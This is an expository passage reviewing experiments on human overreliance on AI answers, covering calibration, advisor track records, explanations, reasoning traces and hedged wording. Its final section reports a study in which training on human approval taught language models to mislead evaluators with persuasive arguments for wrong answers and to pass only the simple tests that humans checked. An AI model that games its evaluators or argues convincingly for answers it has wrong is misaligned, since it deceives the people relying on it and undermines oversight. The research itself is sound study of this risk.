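| Study | Stakes | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
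|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions and got fewer of them right. They were also much more confident in Study 2, the only study that measured confidence. Average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale when there were no stakes, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when there were.

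The loss of accuracy shows that people used the AI on some questions they would have answered correctly alone. If they had used it only for questions they would otherwise have skipped, the number of correct answers would not have fallen. Without stakes, they got 27.5% right alone and 9.2% with AI, so on at least 18 out of every 100 questions, someone who would have been right alone gave a wrong answer.

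Stakes made people more careful with the AI. In Study 2, they asked for its answer on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and in Study 3, on 4.5 instead of 5.3. Their accuracy with AI rose in all three experiments. Stakes increased "I don't know" answers only modestly, with or without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken this effect, but they found no clear sign that it did.

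Participants lost money by relying on the AI. The rates in the table imply that those with stakes lost 6.0 to 6.4 cents per question when they had AI, and 0.5 to 1.2 cents when they worked alone. They would have lost nothing by declining every question.

In Study 4, the answer appeared without people asking for it. This setup is closer to how people now see AI answers above their search results. "I don't know" answers were about as rare as in the earlier experiments, which rules out the explanation that people answered more often in those experiments because asking for help committed them to using it.

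### Whether wrong advice answers the objection

Whether participants were sensible to delegate to the AI depends on what they had reason to expect from it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the AI's effect can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was usually wrong. They are right that it was unreliable, but the participants didn't know that.

A participant used to better-known models might reasonably have expected the AI to answer most of the questions about these films correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to three such models in July 2026. By the researchers' own list of acceptable answers, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right, missing only the one about Monica's vehicle. Participants had a weaker model, but the researchers didn't show them its name, so they could not take it into account.

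With 10 cents to gain or lose, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 2, people with both AI and stakes were 73.5% confident on average. At that confidence, they would expect to gain 4.7 cents by answering, so it made sense to answer rather than decline. They were too confident, but this was an error of judgement only if they had reason to know better.

Without stakes, "I don't know" had no advantage, because a wrong answer carried no penalty and a guess might have been right. The fall from 44% to 3% in Study 1b therefore shows that people behave differently when an answer is available, but not that they judged badly, since an honest and careful person could also have given the AI's suggestion as her best guess.

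The correct answers that people gave up are better evidence of poor judgement. A participant who clearly remembered red and white uniforms should not have switched to yellow. But people who worked alone were only about 30% confident on average, so many of their correct answers were probably tentative. The researchers didn't ask participants for an answer before giving them the advice, so we can't know how sure people were of the answers they gave up.

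Some of the stored answers also contained clues that they were wrong. One said that Agatha in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* has a pentagram-shaped birthmark on her neck, when it is on her face and shaped like Mexico. A viewer who remembered the birthmark had good reason to distrust what the AI said about her hair, but someone who hadn't seen the film had nothing to check the answer against. Careful checking could therefore help much less here than with a reflection question, where the puzzle contains all the information needed to reject a wrong answer.

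The results without stakes suggest that few people examined the answers closely. Two of the 18 stored answers, a green turtle and white uniforms, match entries on the researchers' list of acceptable answers, so a participant who copied every stored answer would have scored about 11%. People with AI but no stakes scored between 7% and 11%.

Marcoccia and colleagues leave open why people stopped saying "I don't know". People may have trusted the AI, or having an answer available may have made it feel easier to commit to one, or the fluent wording may have suppressed their doubts. If trust is the reason, people should respond at least as strongly to an AI that is usually right, but the researchers haven't tested this. Under the other two explanations, following a wrong answer would look more like an error of judgement, because people would answer even when they had little reason to believe the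 AI.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking people beforehand how often they expect the AI to be right, or by telling them how often it is right, as Liang and colleagues did in their experiments with moving dots. If people knew that an AI was wrong about nearly every film detail and still lost money by giving its answers, they would be making an error of judgement.

Jones and colleagues warned people that the advisor might not always be correct. A chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer still persuaded people 48% of the time when they got no feedback. But people who had been warned that the advisor might sometimes be wrong could still expect it to be right most of the time.

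## Whether people learn when to trust the answer

It can be sensible to follow a wrong answer when there is good reason to expect the AI to be right. Someone who uses a chatbot regularly has a chance to learn how often it is right, and perhaps how to recognise its mistakes.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between how confident a person is that an answer is right and how often it is right. If she is well calibrated, 70% of the answers in which she has 70% confidence are right, and so are 90% of those in which she has 90% confidence. To measure how far she falls short, researchers group the answers by her confidence in them and compare her average confidence in each group with the share that were right:

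calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

A perfectly calibrated person has an error of 0.

Discrimination is the degree to which a person is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. The usual measure is the "area under the curve" (AUC), which is the probability that she was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means her confidence is no guide to which answers are right, and an AUC of 1 means she was more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one.

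A person can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose Maya and Tom each read 100 AI answers, 70 of which are right.

| | Confidence in the 70 right answers | Confidence in the 30 wrong answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tom | 100% | 90% | 0.27 | 1 |

Maya knows exactly how often the AI is right but can't tell which answers are wrong. Tom is far too confident in the wrong answers (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27), but he is always slightly less confident in them than in the right ones. If neither has a better answer, both will accept all 100 of the AI's answers.

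An answer key would help Tom much more than Maya. He could learn to reject any answer he isn't completely certain about, which would rule out exactly the 30 wrong ones. She would learn only that the AI is right 70% of the time, which she already knew, unless she noticed something the wrong answers had in common.

### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

Someone who asks a chatbot about an LSAT question makes at least three judgements: how confident she is in her own answer, in the chatbot's answer, and in the chatbot overall. These can differ. For example, she may think highly of the chatbot but doubt its answer to this question.

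Participants in the studies by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues became more confident in their final answers when they had AI. Experimenters can't tell from this measure alone whether participants believed the AI's answers or felt more capable at the task.

When questions are chosen for their difficulty, people's confidence in their own answers is a poor guide to whether they are right. Jones and colleagues found that answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time. The questions had two options, so random guessing would have been wrong about 50% of the time.

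### What readers can tell from a single answer

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. When it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can treat the probability it gave each option as its confidence in that option. Chatbot users normally see only the model's words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the model's confidence with that of people who had read its answer.

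In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 AI answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence by asking it whether its own answer was true.

| Model and questions | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | AUC, model | AUC, readers |
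|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, exam questions | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

UC Irvine (2025), announcing the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, calls the two differences between model and reader the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. The discrimination gap is the more consistent. Readers were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one only about 60% of the time, whichever model had written them. The models assigned the right answer a higher probability at least 75% of the time.

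The calibration gap was large for the exam questions, where readers were mostly too confident, and small for trivia. Some of the readers' error comes from how the researchers chose the questions. To get a range of model confidence, they included many questions on which the model was unsure. GPT-4o got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. A reader who knew that GPT-4o gets 85% of such questions right would have looked overconfident by 22 points. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were nearly as confident in wrong answers as in right ones.

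In the experiments with GPT-3.5, readers who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right were not clearly better at spotting GPT-3.5's mistakes on that topic. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people gave the model's answer as their own 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, slightly less often than the model's answers they had rejected, which were right 39% of the time.

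These models are now out of date, but a model's words can still be a poor guide to its internal confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple statistical model that uses a language model's internal activity to predict how often it will get a question right. The predictions were well calibrated even when the language model hadn't been asked about its confidence, but they did not match the confidence it expressed in words. Steyvers and colleagues showed that changing a model's wording to better fit its confidence narrows both gaps for readers.

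### What people think they scored

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave participants 20 LSAT logical reasoning problems, with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) beside the problems on the screen. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem, and they rated their confidence after each answer. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had got right.

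The first study had 246 participants, all with ChatGPT. The second had 245 with ChatGPT and 207 without, and the researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

| | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without ChatGPT | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised scores by about three and a half points. People who used it overestimated their scores by nearly four points, but so did people who worked alone. The title of Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, therefore overstates the findings. In the first study, overestimation looked greater than in an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI, but the second study had its own comparison group and showed no such difference.

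The mistake may still have had a different cause with ChatGPT. In the first study, people guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved almost 18 of the 20 problems on average, although a few evidently typed impossible numbers above 20. ChatGPT actually averaged 13.65. Someone who expects it to get 18 right and copies most of its answers will expect a high score too. In their written comments, 59% of participants described relying on it heavily. Aalto University reports that most people rarely sent more than one message per problem. The average in the first study was about 2.4, so a minority must have sent many more.

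If people overestimated their scores because they overestimated ChatGPT, the result depends on the model they used. The larger models that Ku tested in 2026 got at least 92% of LSAT logical reasoning questions right, which is more than 18 out of 20, so the same belief about a current model would be roughly correct.

People's confidence was only weakly related to whether their answers were right, with or without AI. In the first study, their average confidence was 82% in their right answers and 77% in their wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.62. In the second, ChatGPT changed which answers people gave, but the AUC was about the same with it (0.62) as without it (0.61).

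Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the announcement that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The evidence for this is weak. Participants rated their own technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical skill with it. Those who claimed more technical understanding tended to overestimate their scores more, but the correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two studies account for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Practical skill had no clear relationship with overestimation in either study. Because people rated themselves, the correlation could mean that those who overrate their test scores also overrate their knowledge of AI.

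Fernandes and colleagues also report that AI removed the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the lowest scorers overestimate themselves the most. In the raw results of the first study, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring by only 1.7. Their conclusion comes from a statistical model that separates a general tendency to overestimate from people's uncertainty about their own skill. But with ChatGPT's help, more than half of the participants scored between 14 and 16 and nobody scored higher, so there was little difference in skill for them to misjudge. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) proposes instead that AI weakens the link between what people can do and what they produce. A weak reasoner may notice that her unaided answers look weak, but a chatbot lets her hand in the same answer as an expert.

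People underestimate their scores on some tests. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. The group without AI underestimated their scores by about 0.9 points, and the group with ordinary AI help by about 0.5, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Discrimination did not clearly differ between them either.

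### Learning from an advisor's record

Jones and colleagues tested whether people adjust as they gain experience with an AI. In four experiments, participants first answered 30 questions alone and then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a chatbot. The advisor established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer in all, half or none of them. Some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

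The fifth conversation tested the effect of that record. The advisor always argued against the participant's first answer, so anyone who finally agreed with the advisor had changed their answer. The follow rates below count only these final conversations.

| Experiment | People | Feedback | Advisor was right 100% | Right 50% | Right 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chatbot | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
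| 2, chatbot | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, chatbot | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, chatbot | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | 103 | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | 114 | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, chatbot | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people followed an advisor with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no clear difference. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in other ways. Experiment 3 removed this problem by randomly assigning people to get feedback or not, and the result was the same. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so it is not evidence that people preferred the worse advisor.

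Shaw and Nave had combined feedback with a bonus, which left open whether feedback would work alone. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers, so feedback can change how much people rely on an AI even without a bonus.

In Experiment 3, even the "helpful" advisor was wrong in every final conversation. Two-thirds of the people who had learned to trust it gave up a correct answer, so the 67% is not a success rate. Trusting it was reasonable after four right answers in a row, but these people had learned how good the advisor was without learning to recognise a bad answer.

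### The choice of the final question

The follow rates in Experiments 1 and 2 are high partly because the researchers chose a last question on which the participant had been especially unsure, to give persuasion the best chance of showing an effect. Average confidence in the first answer was 21% in Experiment 1 and 23% in Experiment 2, where 0% meant complete uncertainty. At that level, participants who guessed again would switch answers about 40% of the time. In Experiment 3, the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Guessing again would change less than 3% of those answers, but the chatbot changed 42% across its four groups.

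This difference may explain why people in Experiment 1 followed a chatbot 61% of the time after seeing it get four questions wrong. They noticed the errors, since they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. But suppose someone already trusts chatbots as much as if she had seen one get 18 out of 20 questions right. After four more errors, she would put its record at 18 out of 24, or 75%. She should still follow it if she is only about 60% sure of her own answer. If she is 95% sure, she should keep her own answer, and in Experiment 3 only 21% followed the chatbot.

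Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and then lose it rather than gain more. In Experiment 1, when a helpful chatbot disagreed with people in their first conversation, they followed it 80% of the time, which left little room for an increase. In Experiment 4, the rate for the helpful chatbot rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, but this increase could be due to chance.

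But Experiment 3 suggests that people can gain trust when it has more room to rise. Feedback lowered the follow rate for the unhelpful chatbot from 48% to 21%, and was associated with a higher rate for the helpful one, 67% instead of 38%. Some of that increase may come from what people learned about themselves. Each participant discussed two questions that she had confidently got wrong, so feedback also showed her that she had been overconfident.

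### Hints, conversations and human advisors

In Experiment 3, half of the participants saw one line giving the AI's answer without a reason, instead of having a conversation. These hints changed 17% of final answers, compared with 42% for conversations.

A good record helped both kinds of advice. In percentage points, it helped conversations more. The gap between good and bad records was 46 points for conversations and 19 for hints. In terms of odds, the effects were similar, and the main test found no clear difference. The researchers suggest that people may not need to build rapport with a chatbot, and that learning whether its answer is a good or bad sign may be enough. A second measure, based on changes in confidence, narrowly favoured a larger effect for conversations, so it remains unclear whether a good record helps them more.

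Experiment 4 compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisors, who were other participants recruited online. Everyone got feedback. Over all five conversations, including those that began in agreement, people ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the rates were 83% and 50%, so the chatbot had an advantage before it had a track record.

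A perfect record raised the rate at which participants followed the chatbot in the final conversation from 55% to 90%, but raised the rate for human advisors only from 45% to 51%. The human advisors were not experts, and they often argued badly for the answer the researchers had told them to defend. Even when that answer was correct, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 5% for the chatbot. One advisor told a participant that the helium in a balloon makes it defy gravity. Someone who sees that an advisor was right but gave a foolish reason may well conclude that the advisor got lucky.

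An "AI" label can't explain the chatbot's advantage, because participants saw only the words "an advisor". Most of those who talked to the chatbot guessed that it was an AI, but about half of those who talked to a person also thought their advisor was an AI. A comparison with knowledgeable human advisors might give quite different results.

### Whether the truth is more persuasive

Jones and colleagues found that true answers were only slightly easier to argue for than false ones. If the advantage were large, people could learn which answers to trust simply by listening. In the final conversations of Experiment 1, the chatbot persuaded 76% of people when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy on those questions was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. Even after feedback on four earlier questions,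 people had become no better at telling whether the chatbot's answer was right.

The researchers then pooled first and final conversations from all four experiments. The chatbot persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with a true claim and 71% of those who disagreed with a false one. Nearly all of the difference came from confident people. The researchers estimated that the chatbot's success rate was about one percentage point higher for true claims than for false ones when people were 50% confident in their own answer, and 17 points higher when they were 90% confident. Confident people who were right became harder to persuade, while those who were wrong changed their minds almost as readily as before.

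Some of this advantage comes from conversations in which the chatbot stopped defending a false answer. Without them, the average advantage is slightly smaller and no longer statistically clear, though its link with confidence remains. Hints showed no sign of an advantage, so people seem to need an argument they can examine.

Human advisors had more trouble than the chatbot persuading people of false claims. In the final conversations of Experiment 4, they persuaded 65% of people of true claims and 33% of false ones, while the chatbot persuaded 78% and 63%. The humans did worst when arguing for a false answer they had rejected at the start. A person who is used to noticing when a friend is defending a weak case may therefore get less warning when a chatbot does the same.

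### Why hard questions hinder learning

A person can learn from experience that an advisor is unreliable only if she finds out when it was wrong. Mistakes are obvious on easy questions because she already knows the answers, but on a hard question she may accept a wrong answer and count it in the advisor's favour.

She could also judge an advisor by how often it agrees with her. This works if she is usually right, but it fails on hard questions. When there are two options and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

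agreement = (her accuracy × AI's accuracy) + (her error rate × AI's error rate)

| Her own accuracy | Agreement with an AI that is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an AI that is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 50% |
| 55% | 54% | 50% |
| 20% | 26% | 50% |

Suppose someone judges two AIs by how often they agree with her own answers. If she is right 95% of the time, she could reliably tell the better AI from the worse one after about a dozen questions. If she is right 55% of the time, as people were when they felt at least 90% confident in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, she would need roughly 1,200. On a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer, which only 20% of people get right, the better AI would disagree with her more often, so she would trust the worse one.

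Jones and colleagues made agreement uninformative by ensuring that each participant had been right about only two of the first four questions she discussed. An advisor that was always right agreed with her two correct answers and disputed her two wrong ones, while an advisor that was always wrong did the reverse. Without feedback, she saw either advisor agree with two of her confident answers and dispute the other two, so she could judge the advisors only by the quality of their arguments.

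That may be why the result differs from some research on human advice. Jones and colleagues cite two studies in which people learned how good an advisor was without feedback. In one, by Yaniv and Kleinberger in 2000, people estimated the dates of historical events, and an advisor who dated the United States constitution to 1450 would have been obviously wrong. In the other, by Pescetelli and Yeung in 2021, people seem to have trusted advisors who confidently agreed with them. Ordinary chatbot users have such clues whenever they ask about something they partly know. The chatbot experiments are therefore a severe test, and they are most like ordinary use in cases where people ask about things they know little about.

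Even so, participants noticed some signs of unreliability but did not act on them. In Experiment 2, people without feedback rated the always-wrong chatbot as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They had also resisted many of its false claims in the earlier conversations, when they were confident in their own answers. Yet they followed it 89% of the time on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but, without an outside source to settle who was right, not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

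In ordinary life, feedback on whether a chatbot's answer was right is often missing or late. Someone who takes its advice about a career may wait years for the outcome and still not know whether the advice or the job market was responsible. A programmer gets feedback sooner, because she can run the code a chatbot wrote and see at once whether it works.

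## How explanations and wording change reliance on hard questions

A chatbot rarely answers a multiple-choice question with just a letter. It may add a paragraph of reasoning, a few links, or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure". People who can't check the answer have little else to go on, so they may take fluent prose, a confident tone or the mere presence of reasons as a sign that the answer is right.

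An experiment on hard questions measures the effects of both the question's difficulty and the answer's wording and explanation. Suppose people follow wrong advice 30% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. If the advice on the hard questions also came with longer explanations, the explanations could account for some of the increase. To separate the two effects, a researcher can show different people the same answer to the same question with different wording or explanations.

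Explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if explanations of right answers are more convincing. Suppose an AI is right half the time, and its explanations convince a reader 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. An answer that convinces her then has a two in three chance of being right (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4)). If the explanations convince her 80% of the time in both cases, the chance is only one in two. A written argument for a wrong answer may contain no visible mistake, unlike a wrong route drawn on a maze.

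### Explanations of LSAT answers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. Some answered 20 LSAT questions with four options each. Others classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative. The AI that advised them was 65% accurate on the LSAT questions and 84% accurate on the reviews, about the same as people working alone. After each question, participants learned whether they had been right.

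Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews highlighted the words that had counted most towards the AI's verdict. The researchers found no software that could explain LSAT answers reasonably well, so one of them wrote the explanations, using a test preparation book. The book explained only the correct options, so the researcher made up a supporting argument for each wrong one in the same concise style. The LSAT results therefore apply to human-written arguments matched in style, not to a chatbot's own reasoning.

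Explanations made no clear difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the LSAT questions and the beer reviews, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better than those who didn't when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The exception was the book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and the researchers suggest that seeing these obvious mistakes taught them to rely on the AI less. If so, explanations may mislead people mainly when the answer is hard to check, although the three tasks also differed in other ways.

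The researchers also tried explaining the AI's second choice whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their accuracy did not clearly improve. Someone who rejects the AI's answer to an LSAT question still has to find the right one among the other three.

### Explanations and sources from a chatbot

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 participants each answered eight two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta also answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some of Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation written by ChatGPT, some with three links from the AI search engine Perplexity, some with both and some with neither.

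Because half of the answers were right, participants' overall accuracy was the average of how often they accepted right answers and how often they rejected wrong ones.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
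| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The researchers randomly assigned the formats to questions, so question difficulty doesn't explain these differences.

Participants seemed unable to tell good explanations from bad ones. They rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale, and responses with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. For right answers without sources, the share who wanted to ask one was 71% without an explanation and 28% with one.

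The best format depends on how accurate the AI is. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 63% with the answer alone, 69% with sources and 72% with an explanation. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept any answer helps more when most answers are right.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta's answer to one question was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share just under half. People still agreed with these three wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. With only three such questions, some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

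Most participants (189 of 308) also never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful, so this difference doesn't show how much reading the sources helped. The sources were also mostly accurate and relevant, and fabricated or irrelevant links might not have had the same benefit.

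### Showing the model's reasoning

Many recent language models write out a long chain of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Researchers have found that the trace isn't always a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, though it may look like one. Companies often show users a summary instead of the full trace.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations and wording affect readers. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, and recruited secondary-school graduates who knew the basics but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they correctly judged right or wrong. Because participants judged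 the AI's answers rather than giving their own, the experiment measured trust more directly than reliance.

The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw R1's trace, and another saw a summary of it. A third saw arguments for the answer, and a fourth saw arguments for and against it, all written afterwards by another model.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
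|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments for and against. These figures don't support the paper's conclusions that traces make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct, and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

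Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, so two percentages could easily differ by 10 points by chance. The fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9% is therefore too small to show that giving arguments on both sides helps. In the researchers' example, R1's answer was correct, and the case against it only lists mistakes that someone might have made.

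A full trace may help readers because it shows where the model was uncertain as well as what it concluded. In the same example, R1's trace includes the question "Is that property always valid?" and then a check. The one-sided argument leaves this out, and the model that wrote it had not solved the problem. Yet participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% of the traces.

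When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they didn't. Traces that seem clear may persuade people. But participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so they may also have rated a trace as helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people chains of reasoning that contained errors. Those who agreed more with the model's verdict and trusted it more detected fewer of the errors. The study also leaves open whether people overlook mistakes in an argument because they like its conclusion, or accept the conclusion because they missed the mistakes.

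### Hedges and confident wording

A chatbot can also say how sure it is, and unlike a standing disclaimer, this wording can vary from one answer to the next. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. The rate was 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". It was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", though these mean nearly the same thing. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so part of the difference between those two may be chance.

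In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in AI answers to difficult medical questions. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions and could look up anything. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For one of these three groups, half the answers included a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", and the third saw no hedges.

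People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. A further analysis suggested that they were more accurate because they followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but these could have been due to chance. That alone doesn't show that first-person hedges work better, because the difference between the two kinds of hedge may also be due to chance.

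The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right. If people had only rejected hedged answers, they would have avoided as many right answers as wrong ones, and their accuracy would have stayed the same. Their accuracy improved, which suggests that the hedges led them to use other evidence, such as their own knowledge or a web search. Hedges might help less in an LSAT experiment that forbids outside help, because people who doubt an answer have only their own reasoning to use.

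The effect of wording also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Each person saw trivia questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with 30 in English and 30 in their other language. For each question, they saw only the opening words of the AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on that answer or look it up themselves.

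The researchers used the 60 hardest geography questions from a trivia website to encourage people to rely on the AI instead of their own knowledge. The results therefore apply to questions that people mostly can't answer, and wording may matter less when they can. Participants never saw the answers themselves, so they could judge only the AI's wording.

People relied on strongly worded answers 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. Japanese speakers also relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so readers may treat them as normal speech rather than a warning. The same people answered in both languages, so a generally more trusting group can't explain the difference between Japanese and English.

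Rathi and colleagues combined these reliance rates with the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong, measured on a separate set of exam questions. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, that share was 14.9% in Japanese and 11.3% in English. If people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, they would rely on a wrong answer in about 11.7% of strongly worded cases in Japanese (0.789 × 14.9%) and 7.5% in English.

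Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain statements, such as "The answer is", even more than on emphatic ones. If an experimenter scripts a chatbot to simply state a wrong answer, the answer therefore sounds confident even without any expression of confidence, and participants may overrely on it more than if the chatbot had hedged.

### Training on human approval

The wording of a chatbot's answers depends partly on its training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the language model to score well on those predictions. If the raters can't check the answers, this could reward a model for sounding right even when its answers are wrong.

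Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks. In one, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a story was correct. They could see the story and the model's argument for one of the answers. The stories were about 3,700 words long and would take around 15 minutes to read. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own test cases.

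The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using either ratings of arguments about similar stories or general ratings of chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because the students mostly checked programs with simple tests.

| Task | Accepted wrong answers before training | Accepted wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
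| Reading, general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more accurate, but people accepted many more of their wrong answers. Wen and colleagues calculated the acceptance rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had two options, so the wrong answer was the same both times, but the argument for it was different. This is strong evidence that the way an argument is written can change how often people accept a wrong answer, even when the question is equally hard.

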